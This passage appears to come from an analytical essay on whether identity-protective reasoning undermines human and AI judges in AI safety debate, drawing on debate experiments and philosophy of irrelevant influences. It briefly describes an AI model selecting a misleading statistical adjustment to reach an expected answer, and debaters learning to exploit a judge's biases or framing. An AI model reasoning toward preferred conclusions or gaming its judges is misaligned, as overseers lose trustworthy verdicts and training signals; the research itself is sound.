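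The design deals with two of the problems in Kahan's climate example. None of the participants had seen evidence about this protest, so earlier exposure could not explain the results. Random assignment means that the groups that saw each version had similar prior beliefs on average, so a difference between versions must come from the description. Kahan recommends grouping participants by identity rather than by existing opinions, because otherwise the experimenter cannot tell identity-protective reasoning from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. Rahman and colleagues grouped their judges by beliefs about Covid-19, so their comparison cannot separate the two.

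However, the design does not fully answer the objection about excludability. Someone who has read about blockades outside abortion clinics may expect anti-abortion protesters to block doors, and so may see blocking in an unclear shot. The description would then affect their judgement through that expectation, whether or not they wanted to see the protesters misbehave.

Another study that Kahan describes comes closer to changing only the motive. Participants with pro-market views, who tended to be sceptical about climate change, rated evidence for global warming as much stronger after reading about geoengineering, a technological fix that could make emission limits unnecessary. Participants with anti-market views found the evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about the need for stricter limits. The possibility of a fix has little bearing on whether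 the planet is warming, so prior beliefs or trust in the source cannot easily explain the change. Still, Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that researchers have yet to manipulate people's motives cleanly.

Kahan's design is also harder to apply to questions of value. He developed it for disputes about facts, where evidence has a likelihood ratio that people can assess well or badly. The claim that people should decide how they die has no such ratio, and no calculation gives the weight a judge should attach to it. If left-leaning judges find the claim more persuasive than right-leaning judges do, the two groups may simply hold different values.

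Comparing versions is more informative, even on value questions. Suppose right-leaning judges accept an argument about personal choice when a gun owners' association makes it but reject the same words from an abortion-rights group. Stable differences in values cannot explain that change, because the judges' values are the same on average in both versions. But the judges may have taken the words as a claim about limiting the state in one version and about control over one's body in the other. A religious judge might also give an argument more weight when their church endorses it because they regard the church as a moral authority. Their identity would then affect the verdict through a belief about who is wise on moral questions, and that belief might be sincere and open to argument.

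*Mind the Gap* used party labels to study a value judgement directly. In its survey, 2,030 people in the United States judged how justified it was for people at a political rally to beat up opponents who had disrupted it without violence. The organisers were Republicans, Democrats or of no stated party. The version without parties helps to show whether respondents excuse their own side, condemn the other or both. Even so, a respondent might imagine a more threatening disruption when the other party is responsible, so a difference in verdicts could reflect beliefs about facts the description leaves out.

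### Tests designed to detect the motive

Some experiments give people information that should have no effect on an unbiased person. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), participants first gave an estimate that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They were then told that the answer was higher or lower, and judged whether that message was true. An unbiased participant would trust both messages equally. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, cite this work as a particularly sharp test, and note that participants tended to trust messages that moved them in the direction they preferred. A researcher could use this design for a factual premise, such as the share of patients who outlive a six-month prognosis, but not for the question of whether a state should allow assisted dying, which has no number to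 estimate.

Little and Nunnari's own test varies the order in which people receive information, so it can work with ordinary political arguments. If someone treats an endorsement only as information, they should reach the same conclusion whether they see it before or after the arguments. If the endorsement makes them want to favor a particular conclusion, it should have more influence when it comes first, because it can then affect how they read the arguments.

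In one study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans saw six real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. An endorsement from politicians in the participant's own party, rather than the other party, raised support by about 12 points, roughly twice the effect of reading a reason in favour instead of one against. When the endorsement came first, its estimated effect was slightly smaller, and the confidence interval ruled out an increase of more than one point. Someone who saw only the 12-point effect might easily have taken it as proof of identity-protective reasoning.

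In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those who argued for the proposition ended up about 7 points more likely to support it than those who argued against it. When they learned it beforehand, the difference was 4.7 points larger. Judges in AI debate usually evaluate arguments without making them, so they are closer to the participants in the first experiment. However, Little and Nunnari chose propositions without an established party position, and assisted dying may produce stronger loyalties. This test would also miss a motive that had already shaped a judge's prior beliefs but didn't affect how they read new arguments. Little and Nunnari say that almost no design could detect such a motive.

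With AI judges, researchers can also look at the work behind a verdict. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four AI systems identical medical data and asked whether an exposure, either alcohol or Covid-19 vaccination, caused throat cancer. Yang had separately confirmed that all four considered alcohol the likelier cause. In one dataset the exposure was harmful, but an inappropriate statistical adjustment made the harm look smaller. In another the exposure was harmless, but the same adjustment could make it look harmful.

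With the harmful exposure, the model GLM-5.2 chose the inappropriate adjustment in 72% of vaccine runs and 40% of alcohol runs. With the harmless one, it did so in none of the vaccine runs and 20% of the alcohol runs. GLM-5.2 tended to use the adjustment when it gave the expected answer, whereas a fixed belief that the two exposures need different analyses would have produced the same pattern both times. Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, though it may also partly reflect a sensible habit of looking for mistakes when a result seems implausible. GPT-5.6 Sol never settled on the inappropriate adjustment with either label, so not all AI systems behave this way.

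Part of the effect came from how GLM-5.2 understood the task. In the harmful case, it concluded in 100% of runs that alcohol caused cancer, but in only 12% that vaccination did, a gap of 88 points. The gap fell to 72 points when Yang specified that the question was about the exposure's total effect, and to 54 when Yang also made clear which measurements came after the exposure. An experimenter who finds an identity effect in a debate could likewise clarify the question and rerun the test. If the effect shrinks, some of it probably came from judges reading the question differently or lacking information.

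### Causes that cancel out

When causes work in opposite directions, identity can change many verdicts without producing a net identity effect. Suppose the debater for no cites a survey in which many patients changed their minds after asking for help to die. When the source is a conservative institute, 60 of 100 right-leaning judges say no. If the source were a progressive institute instead, 15 of those 60 would switch to yes because they distrust such institutes. Another 15 judges would switch from yes to no, reasoning that a progressive institute would publish such a figure only if it had to. The total would still be 60, even though the label changed 30 verdicts. The experimenter cannot observe these switches because each judge sees only one version.

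Differences between groups can also cancel out. In the second assisted-dying debate, 80% of each group said yes. Left-leaning judges might care more about control over one's own death but also worry more that private insurers would steer patients towards a cheap option. If these two differences were about equally strong, the gap between the groups would be zero even though both groups' politics had affected their verdicts. Asking judges separately about insurers and the value of control could reveal this, as could splitting them by how much they trust each institute.

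Cancellation is always possible but sometimes unlikely. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people interpreted data about Covid-19 topics including masks, lockdowns and vaccines. Each scenario had two versions, whose data showed opposite effects. Democrats and Republicans differed little in how often they were right, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For cancellation to explain these results, opposing influences would have had to balance in one scenario after another, so it is more likely that politics had little effect on how people read these data. A test built on a single value question makes only one comparison, so a single coincidence could hide an influence.

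## Whether an identity cause discredits a verdict

Even if a researcher overcame these difficulties and proved that identity-protective reasoning produced a particular verdict, that would not by itself show that the verdict is false, that the judge is not justified in it, or that it is poor evidence for anyone else. Each of these claims needs its own argument, because a verdict can be true but unjustified, or unjustified but still useful to other people.

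The claims are hardest to assess when a judge's identity helped them notice something real. Suppose the proposed assisted-dying law lets doctors raise the option with patients who have not asked about it. One judge, Ilona, grew up in a persecuted minority. State doctors once sterilised members of this minority without their consent. She thinks the rule wrongs patients like her relatives, who would feel pressured if a state doctor suggested assisted dying, and her verdict is no. The other judges read the same clause and pass over it. Assume Ilona is right that the rule wrongs these patients, and the researcher is also right that she weighed the arguments so as to reach the conclusion her community favours.

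### Why the cause does not make the verdict false

The genetic fallacy is inferring that a belief is false from how someone came to hold it. Whether the rule wrongs patients depends on patients and doctors, not on Ilona's childhood. Anyone who wants to show that her verdict is false has to argue about the rule.

The word "because" makes the fallacy easy to commit. White (2010) begins *You just believe that because* with his belief that a friend's new baby is a boy. He believes this because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and that memory is both a cause of the belief and a good ground for it. "She only says no because of her community" gives a cause but leaves open whether she also has grounds.

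The same kind of reasoning can lead people to both true and false beliefs. Carter and McKenna, in *Skepticism Motivated*, discuss a survey in which Kahan and colleagues asked Americans what most scientists think. Among people on the political left, 68% said most scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, compared with 12% on the right. For the claim that there are safe ways to bury nuclear waste, the figures were 20% and 37% respectively. Reports by the US National Academy of Sciences describe a consensus on both points. If loyalty explains the differences, it moved people on the left closer to the scientists on global warming and further from them on nuclear waste.

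A judge's identity cannot show that a verdict is true, either. Rosen, in *Jerry Cohen An Appreciation*, describes an early paper in which the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that it is inconsistent to say "I believe this as a Catholic". A social role may help explain how a belief arose, but it cannot justify the belief. So Ilona cannot defend her verdict by saying which group she belongs to, but she can defend it with what she learned as a member about how patients respond to doctors they have reason to fear.

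### The argument from irrelevant influences

Cohen later had a similar worry about his own beliefs. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements (roughly, those true by meaning alone and those that depend on facts about the world). Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a lecture in the Gifford Archives, he raises the same problem about politics, comparing his own strongly political upbringing to a religious one because both instil intense belief in things that other people regard as false.

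Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as something that influenced the belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. With that definition, the case against Ilona's confidence goes as follows:

1. Ilona's wish to stay in good standing with her community influenced her verdict, and her standing has no bearing on whether the rule wrongs patients.
2. Learning this gives her good reason to think she may be mistaken, because the same wish would have pushed her towards no if the rule had been harmless.
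3. This reason is independent of her verdict and of the arguments for it, so she cannot dismiss it by repeating those arguments.
4. Anyone with good independent reason to think they are mistaken about something should revise their confidence accordingly, as far as they can.
5. Ilona should therefore be less confident in her verdict.

The fourth step is Vavova's Good Independent Reason Principle. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected this kind of reasoning, arguing that someone whose evidence supports a belief can count it as luck that their upbringing inclined them towards it.

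Vavova answers with a thought experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly people, and leave convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that hidden cues in the video primed half the participants to read the data a particular way, but they don't tell you whether you were in that half. You cannot sensibly reply that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have been in the lucky half, because that reply assumes what is now in doubt. Ilona would make the same mistake if she said that the rule wrongs patients, so she was lucky to grow up where she did.

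Ilona may have better replies. Vavova imagines that Cohen takes a psychology course at Oxford on how charismatic teachers sway students, and learns there why Harvard students are more susceptible. He would not have known this without going to Oxford, but he may use it because it doesn't depend on his view of the analytic/synthetic distinction. Likewise, Ilona may use knowledge she owes to her upbringing. If she had sensed pressure on patients at other clinics and later inquiries had confirmed it, she would have independent evidence that she is good at recognising it. If the inquiries had mostly found nothing, she would have a further reason to doubt herself.

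The other judges also have reason to examine themselves. They may have missed the problem because nobody in their families had cause to fear a doctor, which is also an influence of upbringing. People can easily apply this kind of argument only to their opponents. Ballantyne (2015) recalls that the philosopher Hilary Putnam, after long and patient discussions with Robert Nozick failed to settle a dispute, attributed Nozick's error to a "complex of emotions and judgments". If researchers looked for loyalty only in the minority's verdicts, the majority could dismiss Ilona in much the same way.

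### Whether the argument spreads to all moral beliefs

Upbringing influences nearly everyone's moral, political and religious beliefs. If every such influence were a good reason to suspect error, people would have to lose confidence in almost all of those beliefs. A review of Cohen's book in New Left Review finds the charge of irrationality strained, since few people would call their beliefs irrational because a case they have not heard might be just as strong. This is a weak reply to the Oxford example, where both groups had heard the same arguments. Boot's essay, also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, argues that Cohen's reasoning is fallacious.

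According to Vavova, White traces the problem to the argument's hidden requirement that we have independent grounds for thinking our own reasoning reliable. Traditional arguments for scepticism rely on the same requirement, and nobody can meet it for all their beliefs at once. White concludes that we must sometimes be able to rely legitimately on our own reasoning without independent support. He thinks any force left in Cohen's worry comes from the fact that other intelligent people disagree.

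Vavova's principle requires less. People must revise a belief when they have positive reason to think they are mistaken, but they don't have to prove themselves reliable first. In Vavova's example, a friend who remarks that you might be a brain in a vat gives you no new reason for doubt, but a friend who confesses to having tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in one does. People can have reason to doubt a belief even when nobody disputes it. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole population into agreement, anyone who learned of it would still have reason to doubt what they believed.

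This narrower principle protects everyday beliefs from general scepticism but still applies to many contested moral ones. Vavova thinks Cohen plausibly should revise his view, because he considered the two universities equally good places to learn philosophy, yet their students reached opposite conclusions. Someone who thinks left-leaning and right-leaning families are equally good at raising thoughtful people is in much the same position on assisted dying.

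Opposite conclusions imply an error only if the question has a single right answer, and some value questions may not have one. Even on such questions, identity could lead a judge to break their own standards, for example by demanding large samples only from surveys they dislike. Vavova makes this point against permissivists, who hold that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one rational response.

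The principle also does not apply when a belief is so basic that we have nothing independent to test it against. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose other beliefs all rest on the analytic/synthetic distinction. A judge who had to set aside the belief that other people's suffering matters might have nothing left to assess a moral argument with. Ilona can question one rule about doctors while keeping the rest of her moral beliefs, so this exception does not cover her verdict.

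For Ilona, the result depends on how well she has recognised pressure in the past, and her record may be mixed. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* examines "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief causes worry but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that a person in this position has a practical reason to do something in response. Ilona might keep her verdict and ask a doctor she trusts to make the best case for the rule.

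### When a true belief rests on the wrong basis

Vavova asks what people should do once they learn about an influence. Carter and McKenna ask whether politically motivated reasoning leaves a belief unjustified even if the belief is true and the person never finds out about the reasoning.

Carter and McKenna imagine Tim, a student who trusts whatever opinions the people around him approve of. His family praises sound climate science, so he believes that humans are warming the planet. His counterpart, Tim*, is equally trusting but grows up in a family that dismisses climate science, so he denies that humans are warming the planet. Tim's belief is true, and he has excellent evidence for it, but he accepts that evidence only because people around him approve of it. Carter and McKenna conclude that Tim has good reasons for his belief but does not properly base it on them, so he is not justified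 in holding it.

Tim could be defended as sensibly deferring to recognised authorities. Carter and McKenna accept that deference is reasonable when someone has grounds to think the authority is likely to be right, but they deny that shared values provide such grounds, "at least on factual matters like global warming". They acknowledge that some philosophers disagree. In debates about values, though, a judge who shares a bishop's or a campaigner's basic commitments may have some reason to trust their view of what matters. The argument against Tim is therefore weaker when the question is whether a life should end early than when it is about temperatures.

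Another reply is that Tim does believe for good reasons, unlike a juror who hears compelling testimony but convicts out of racism. Carter and McKenna respond with the example of Rae, who irrationally thinks that only French mapmakers are reliable. She rejects three pieces of evidence when an Italian, Giacomo Gastaldi, presents them, but accepts them when they come from the Frenchman Pierre Desceliers. Her belief then rests on good evidence, but whether she accepted that evidence depended on the mapmaker's nationality. That seems to be a defect, and Tim has it too if his case has the same structure.

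Carter and McKenna grant that actual beliefs have more complicated causes than Tim's, so their conclusion may not apply to everyone who agrees with their own side. Ilona's upbringing, for example, gave her a motive to say no, but it also taught her to recognise pressure from doctors. If she accepted the objection to the rule only because her community would approve, then, like Tim, she is not justified, even though she is right. If she accepted it because she recognised the pressure, her basis is sound. Carter and McKenna's examples involve one cause at a time, so they don't settle whether she is justified if both causes were at work and either would have been enough. A mirrored question, which applies the same rule to patients from a group that Ilona's community dislikes, could help show whether loyalty influenced her.

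Warning judges that they may be biased could also undermine well-reasoned verdicts. Carter and McKenna describe Diane, who, like Tim, grows up around good climate science, but who accepts the evidence because it strikes her as good. She then reads research on motivated reasoning and realises that she cannot rule it out in herself by introspection. On one influential account of justification, she loses her justification if she takes this possibility to undermine her belief. Carter and McKenna take no position on whether she does. If the account is right, telling a whole panel that identity affected some of its verdicts could leave even the judges who reasoned well without justification for theirs.

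### What a training signal needs from a verdict

Training rewards the winner whether or not the judge was justified, so a verdict's value depends on how well it separates better answers from worse ones. The likelihood ratio can express this by comparing how often a judge objects to a proposal that wrongs somebody with how often they object to one that doesn't.

| Invented figures | Objects when the proposal wrongs patients | Objects when it does not | Likelihood ratio of an objection |
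|---|---|---|---|
| Ilona | 90 of 100 debates | 30 of 100 debates | 3 |
| Another judge | 20 of 100 debates | 15 of 100 debates | 1.3 |

Ilona raises twice as many false alarms as the other judge, and some of them may come from loyalty. Her objections are still better evidence than the other judge's, because she misses far fewer real wrongs. Her approval is even more informative. She approves the proposal in 10 of 100 debates where it wrongs patients and in 70 of 100 where it doesn't, so her approval is 7 times as likely when the proposal doesn't wrong patients. The other judge's approval is about equally likely either way. Dropping Ilona from the panel because a test had found identity-protective reasoning would make the training signal worse. A judge who objected in every debate would be equally likely to object whether or not the proposal wronged patients, so their verdicts would carry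 no information even when they were right.

Nobody can measure these rates directly on a value question, and training can change them. If Rae judged debates about maps, a debater could win by crediting its evidence to Desceliers and lose by crediting the same evidence to Gastaldi. Training on those verdicts would teach the debater to cite French mapmakers whether or not their maps were accurate, even if every verdict was correct.

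Debaters could exploit Ilona's history too. If the side arguing "no" won whenever it mentioned the sterilisations, it would learn to mention them even in debates about vaccination schedules and hospital parking. If her false alarms then rose from 30 to 75 in 100 while she still caught 90 of 100 real wrongs, her likelihood ratio would fall from 3 to 1.2, slightly below the other judge's.

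## Value questions have no known right answer to score against

To measure how often Ilona objects to proposals that wrong patients, a researcher would first have to know which proposals do, without relying on the judges. This requires ground truth, a correct answer that someone knows independently of the debate and can score verdicts against. The detective debates had ground truth because each story had a solution, but debates about assisted dying have no known correct answer.

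### Debate is meant for questions that nobody can mark

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* explains why this is a particular problem for debate. Developers want debate for questions where no other source of truth exists, because if they had one, they would train the AI system on it directly. Without one, they can't measure whether debate produced the correct answer.

The OpenAI researchers' response is to experiment on questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. Their nine criteria for choosing a task include that the true answers are known, that the wrong answers sound plausible, and that the judge can check some of the facts. They expected the criteria to conflict, and warned that experiments on ethical biases might make reliable ground truth harder to find, especially on subjects where people disagree a lot.

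Judges can be scored against an answer that isn't certain. In one informal debate, two people who knew quantum computing argued about how fast a quantum computer could solve a standard logic problem. Nobody has proved the answer, but both debaters believed the same answer, and one of them lied. All the judges correctly identified the honest debater.

An experimenter could not easily establish the right answer to a moral question. They could find two ethicists who agree about assisted dying, but they could also find two who agree on the opposite answer. Scoring judges against either pair's answer would measure only whether the judges agree with that pair.

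Theorists still start from this difficulty. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that many tasks people want AI systems to do have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, so people have to check the results themselves.

### Two studies that scored judges with opposed beliefs

Rahman and colleagues needed a topic on which people hold strong opposing beliefs and for which fact-checked answers exist. They found few datasets with both and chose Covid-19, using 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific journal articles. In each debate, two copies of the AI model GPT-4o argued over three rounds about whether one claim was true, and the judge could question either copy. The 68 judges, selected from 650 candidates, completed 448 debate sessions.

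After debate, the mainstream judges were right 71.1% of the time and the sceptics 69.0%, so both groups were still wrong nearly a third of the time. Without the answer key, the experimenters could have compared the groups but could not have discovered the errors they shared.

Rahman and colleagues say that debate equalises performance across belief groups, but their evidence is weaker than it appears from the final figures. The groups' accuracy differed by about two points both before and after the debates, so debate had hardly any gap to close. Support for the claim comes from the comparison with consultancy, which left the sceptics about eight points ahead, but the difference in gap size between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

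The study also does not show that the groups were equally accurate after debate. Mainstream judges' odds of a correct verdict were an estimated 1.10 times those of sceptics, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.71. If sceptics are right 69% of the time, that interval is consistent with mainstream judges being right from about 61% to 79% of the time.

Similar accuracy can also hide disagreement about particular claims, just as pooled totals can. If each group gave one verdict per claim, groups with accuracies of 71.1% and 69.0% could disagree on anywhere from about 2% to about 60% of the claims.

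The answer key was most useful for interpreting changes of mind. Mainstream judges changed their answer in 24.1% of debates and 38.3% of consultancies. They abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and a wrong one in about 15.5%. In consultancies, the figures were 22.9% and about 15.4%. So the two methods corrected mistakes about equally often, and debate did better because it led fewer judges to abandon correct answers. On a value question, an experimenter would see only that judges changed their minds less often in debates, which could mean that debate protects people from bad arguments or that it makes them stubborn.

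The NeurIPS conference version of Rahman and colleagues' study keeps these Covid-19 figures and adds claims about climate change. Across the two topics, debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points.

Carro and colleagues (2026) note that politically polarised topics often have no objective answer to score against. They wanted topics with clear answers on which laypeople would still have some prior beliefs, so they chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and mirror-image molecules. They first asked each person a general question, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The debate then addressed a narrower one, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research.

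The study had 507 participants in five conditions. The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (38 to 53 correct answers) comes from the 92 who each judged one debate alone and answered the same question before and after it. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it.

These groups were far apart in accuracy, unlike the Covid-19 judges. The 47 people who started with the correct general belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2%, and the 45 who started with the false one improved from 20.0% to 44.4%. The gap shrank from about 42 points to 26, but the second group was still wrong more than half the time. The improvement was statistically significant for all 92 people together (p = 0.028) but not for either group separately. Some of the initial gap comes from how Carro and colleagues formed the groups, since someone who doubts that supersonic airliners ever flew will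 probably also get a question about banning them wrong. Political or religious groups would rarely differ so clearly in what they know.

Even here, the ground truth is open to dispute. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from sources they considered reliable, and no domain experts verified them. One general statement they count as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A well-informed judge who doesn't count simple tissues as organs might reject it, and the study would then classify that judge as mistaken. An answer key for a value question such as assisted dying would be much harder to defend.

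### The carry-over to related questions

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of a debate extends beyond the question debated. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. After reading about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Before the debate, 50.6% answered the first question correctly, and afterwards 58.4% answered the second correctly.

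The reported p-value for this result is 1.0, partly because Carro and colleagues adjusted it for the number of tests they ran. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from chance if the judges were only guessing. Without the adjustment, 52 correct answers out of 89 would have a p-value of about 0.14. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, which includes both guessing and a sizeable benefit, so the result does not prove that nothing carried over.

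They nevertheless suggest that the benefit transfers, because people who answered a related question after the debate did about as well as people who answered the debated question. The difference was 0.8 points, but its confidence interval extends about 14 points in either direction. The study could easily have missed a real difference, so this is weak evidence that the two groups perform equally well.

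The design also favored carry-over from one question to the next. Both debaters had to argue in line with a general position on the topic, so a debate about American policy was partly about whether supersonic airliners had flown. Someone who learned that they had flown could work out the answer to the question about the accident. A debate about a law on assisted dying may contain no single fact that would settle the next question, for example one about compulsory treatment.

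### Moral questions and the measurements that remain

In a 2025 study, Carro and colleagues had AI models debate questions with no known right answer. They began with 250 moral scenarios and 50 contentious questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They kept the 145 on which none of the four AI debaters changed its position when the question was reworded. This may have removed some of the hardest questions, since a model is more likely to change its position when the arguments on each side are about equally strong.

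A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate, and Carro and colleagues could not compute its accuracy. They measured how often each debater won, how persuasive each was on a scale like the one used to rank chess players, and how consistently the judge favoured the same answer when different models argued for it.

The judge's agreement with itself across repeated debates on the same question was about 85%, compared with 78% for consultancy. Carro and colleagues think this shows that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. That is plausible, but they also note that some positions may be easier to defend. If one answer has better arguments, a good judge will choose it repeatedly no matter who presents them. Without ground truth, an experimenter cannot tell whether the judge's consistency comes from its prior beliefs or from the quality of the arguments.

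Their two measures of argument also disagreed. Debaters won more often when they defended positions they had taken before the debate. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing who had written them or what the writer believed, it tended to rate arguments against the writer's own position as clearer and more relevant. An experimenter could check which measure better predicts the truth on factual questions, but the data give no way to tell whether to trust the verdicts or the ratings on moral ones.

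Judges' confidence is another possible substitute for accuracy, since they can report it about any question, but its value as a signal depends on how they became confident. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall after debates, and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. After consultancy, average confidence rose from about 57 to 73, but accuracy did not improve. The researchers could detect this difference only because the questions had known answers.

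Agreement among judges has similar limits. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of the same AI model discuss a debate after reading it. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Minority judges with the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. This last difference may be due to chance, but the discussions clearly produced agreement without reliably improving verdicts. On a value question, the experimenter could observe only the agreement.

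Carro and colleagues considered including subjective questions in the 2026 study but decided against it. Such questions could show whether debate changes people's beliefs, but a change would not necessarily mean better judgement or a better training signal. They plan a separate study that uses other measures, such as bias and fairness.

### From factual questions to value questions

Nobody can score verdicts on value questions, so the case for using debate on those questions has to rest on questions that researchers can score. The argument is that debate makes judges with opposed beliefs more accurate about facts, so it will also improve their verdicts about values. It depends on several premises, some much better supported than others.

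Debate must first improve judgement about facts. The evidence that it does so for human judges is reasonably good. Accuracy rose in both studies of opposed beliefs, although human judges in the earlier experiments by Michael and colleagues did no better with debate than with consultancy when GPT-4 was the debater. The results for AI judges are mixed. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

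When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a general belief, debate pushed it further in that direction. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. These changes are small, but they show how debate could widen a gap between groups of judges while barely changing average accuracy. If AI judges decide most debates, the premise is doubtful even for factual questions.

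The improvement must also come from an ability that judges can apply to a new subject. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* treats whether judging ability transfers in this way as an open question, and says that trust in debate depends on the answer, particularly when there is no independent source of truth. Expertise often fails to transfer between fields, but skill at evaluating arguments might transfer. The carry-over experiment is the closest these studies come to testing this, and it was inconclusive even for two questions about the same aircraft.

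Judges need a way to check the debaters' claims. The OpenAI researchers give the example of a coin flip that only the debaters have seen. Debating the result is not useful because the judge can't test either claim. The theory of debate depends on a similar condition. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), research on supervising stronger AI systems generally assumes problems whose solutions can be certified as correct. For example, an AI system can prove that a set of logical conditions can all hold at once by presenting one case in which they do, which the judge can check.

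Only part of a value question can be checked. A judge deciding a debate on assisted dying can look up how often doctors misjudge a prognosis, but not how much control over one's own death matters. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack, rather than when it has to change a belief they already hold. If so, debate should improve the factual part of the verdict and may do little for the rest.

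Debate also depends on honest debaters having an advantage. On a factual question, one debater usually has to defend something false, which the other can expose. On a value question, either debater can win or lose while saying only true things. Suppose a survey finds that one patient in ten felt pressured to ask for help to die. A debater opposing assisted dying can cite that figure, while a debater supporting it can report that nine in ten did not feel pressured. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes this kind of risk for oversight in general. The framing of truthful evidence can affect how people interpret it, so a judge may correctly verify a statement and still accept an interpretation that a debater chose strategically. The opponent can point out the framing but has no false statement to refute.

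Finally, results from questions that researchers can score carry over to those they can't only if identity influences judges about as strongly on both. But the topics on which people have the strongest prior beliefs often have no agreed answer to score against. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar subjects. Covid-19 is a better test because many people have strong feelings about it, but a claim about how well cloth masks filter particles still engages a person's loyalties less than a question about abortion or euthanasia. Results from scored questions will therefore tend to understate the influence of identity on unscored ones.

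A weaker version of the inference survives these objections. The OpenAI researchers think a relative result, such as one form of debate being more reliable than another, is more likely to hold in new settings than an absolute one. Debate did better than consultancy with human judges in both studies of opposed beliefs. That is some reason to prefer debate for value questions too, particularly because a single adviser could frame every fact unopposed, but it is no reason to expect verdicts to be right 70% of the time. Researchers could also score the factual parts of a value question separately, for instance by asking judges of an assisted-dying debate how often doctors misjudge a prognosis. This would show whether the debate had informed the judges, but not whether they had reached the right conclusion.

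### Three views of what a right answer would be

The inference also assumes that value questions have right answers that judges can get closer to. People disagree about whether they do, and the meaning of an identity effect depends on which view one takes. The table applies three views to the assisted-dying example.

| Invented result | One right answer for everyone | Right answer depends on the judge's values | No right answer |
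|---|---|---|---|
| With cues, 70% of left-leaning and 30% of right-leaning judges say yes | Half the verdicts are wrong | Possibly no verdict is wrong | The groups have different attitudes |
| Without cues, 80% of each group say yes | Either 20% or 80% are wrong | Anything from none to all may be wrong | The groups have similar attitudes |
| Removing the cues moves right-leaning judges from 30% to 80% yes | At least a quarter of their verdicts across both debates are wrong | At least a quarter are wrong, if the cues were irrelevant | Their attitudes depend on the cues |

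If a value question has one answer that is right for everyone, a gap between groups shows that some judges are wrong, and the earlier calculation of the minimum error rate applies. But nobody can look up that answer to score verdicts against it.

On the second view, a verdict is right if it follows from the judge's own values and an accurate picture of the facts. A 40-point gap between groups could then result from good judgement, and a debate that closed the gap might have done so by leading one group to abandon its own values.

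Comparing versions of a debate is still informative on this view, because removing the identity cues does not change a judge's values. If the same 100 right-leaning judges see both versions and 50 more of them say yes without the cues than with them, at least 50 people gave different verdicts on the same question. Unless the cues told them something relevant, each of those people was wrong in one of the two debates, even if the right answer varies from person to person. Experimenters who are unsure whether value questions have universal answers therefore have a reason to edit cues rather than compare groups.

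The second view creates a different problem for training, because a debate needs one winner. If 70% of left-leaning judges and 30% of right-leaning judges voted yes, as in the debate with cues, a panel of 150 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning judges would give yes 60% of the vote, and a panel with the proportions reversed would give it 40%. The debater for yes would win with the first panel and lose with the second, so the choice of panel would decide what the AI system learned, even if every judge had judged perfectly by their own values.

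On the third view, the question has no right answer, even relative to a judge's values. A verdict expresses an attitude, and a gap shows only that attitudes differ. Judges can still be wrong about facts, and they may object to how they reached a verdict. For example, a judge who learns they said no because of a bishop's name may be unhappy about it without thinking yes was correct. But the reward from such a debate would record which answer the judges liked, so it would make no sense to call the trained system accurate about assisted dying.

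Each of these views can be right about different questions. Whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun may have one answer for everyone, while how much of an inheritance to leave to charity may depend on the giver's values. The verdicts in a particular debate cannot show which view applies, because a 70–30 split is possible under all of these views.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes using what people consider good as the training target. Even if some actions are good in a universal sense, the researchers say, that sense is not yet available to train on. They expect some disagreement between individuals and cultures to persist even after ideal reflection. When a question depends on such a disagreement, they want the AI system to recognise this and either choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right or leave the question to further human deliberation.

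They hope that inaction is usually a safe fallback in the long run, although it may not be the best choice. For assisted dying, better pain relief might be an action that both sides can support. Waiting is harder to regard as neutral, because in a state that prohibits assisted dying, a patient with six months to live cannot legally get it while deliberation continues.

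## Reflection as a standard, and how identity shapes it

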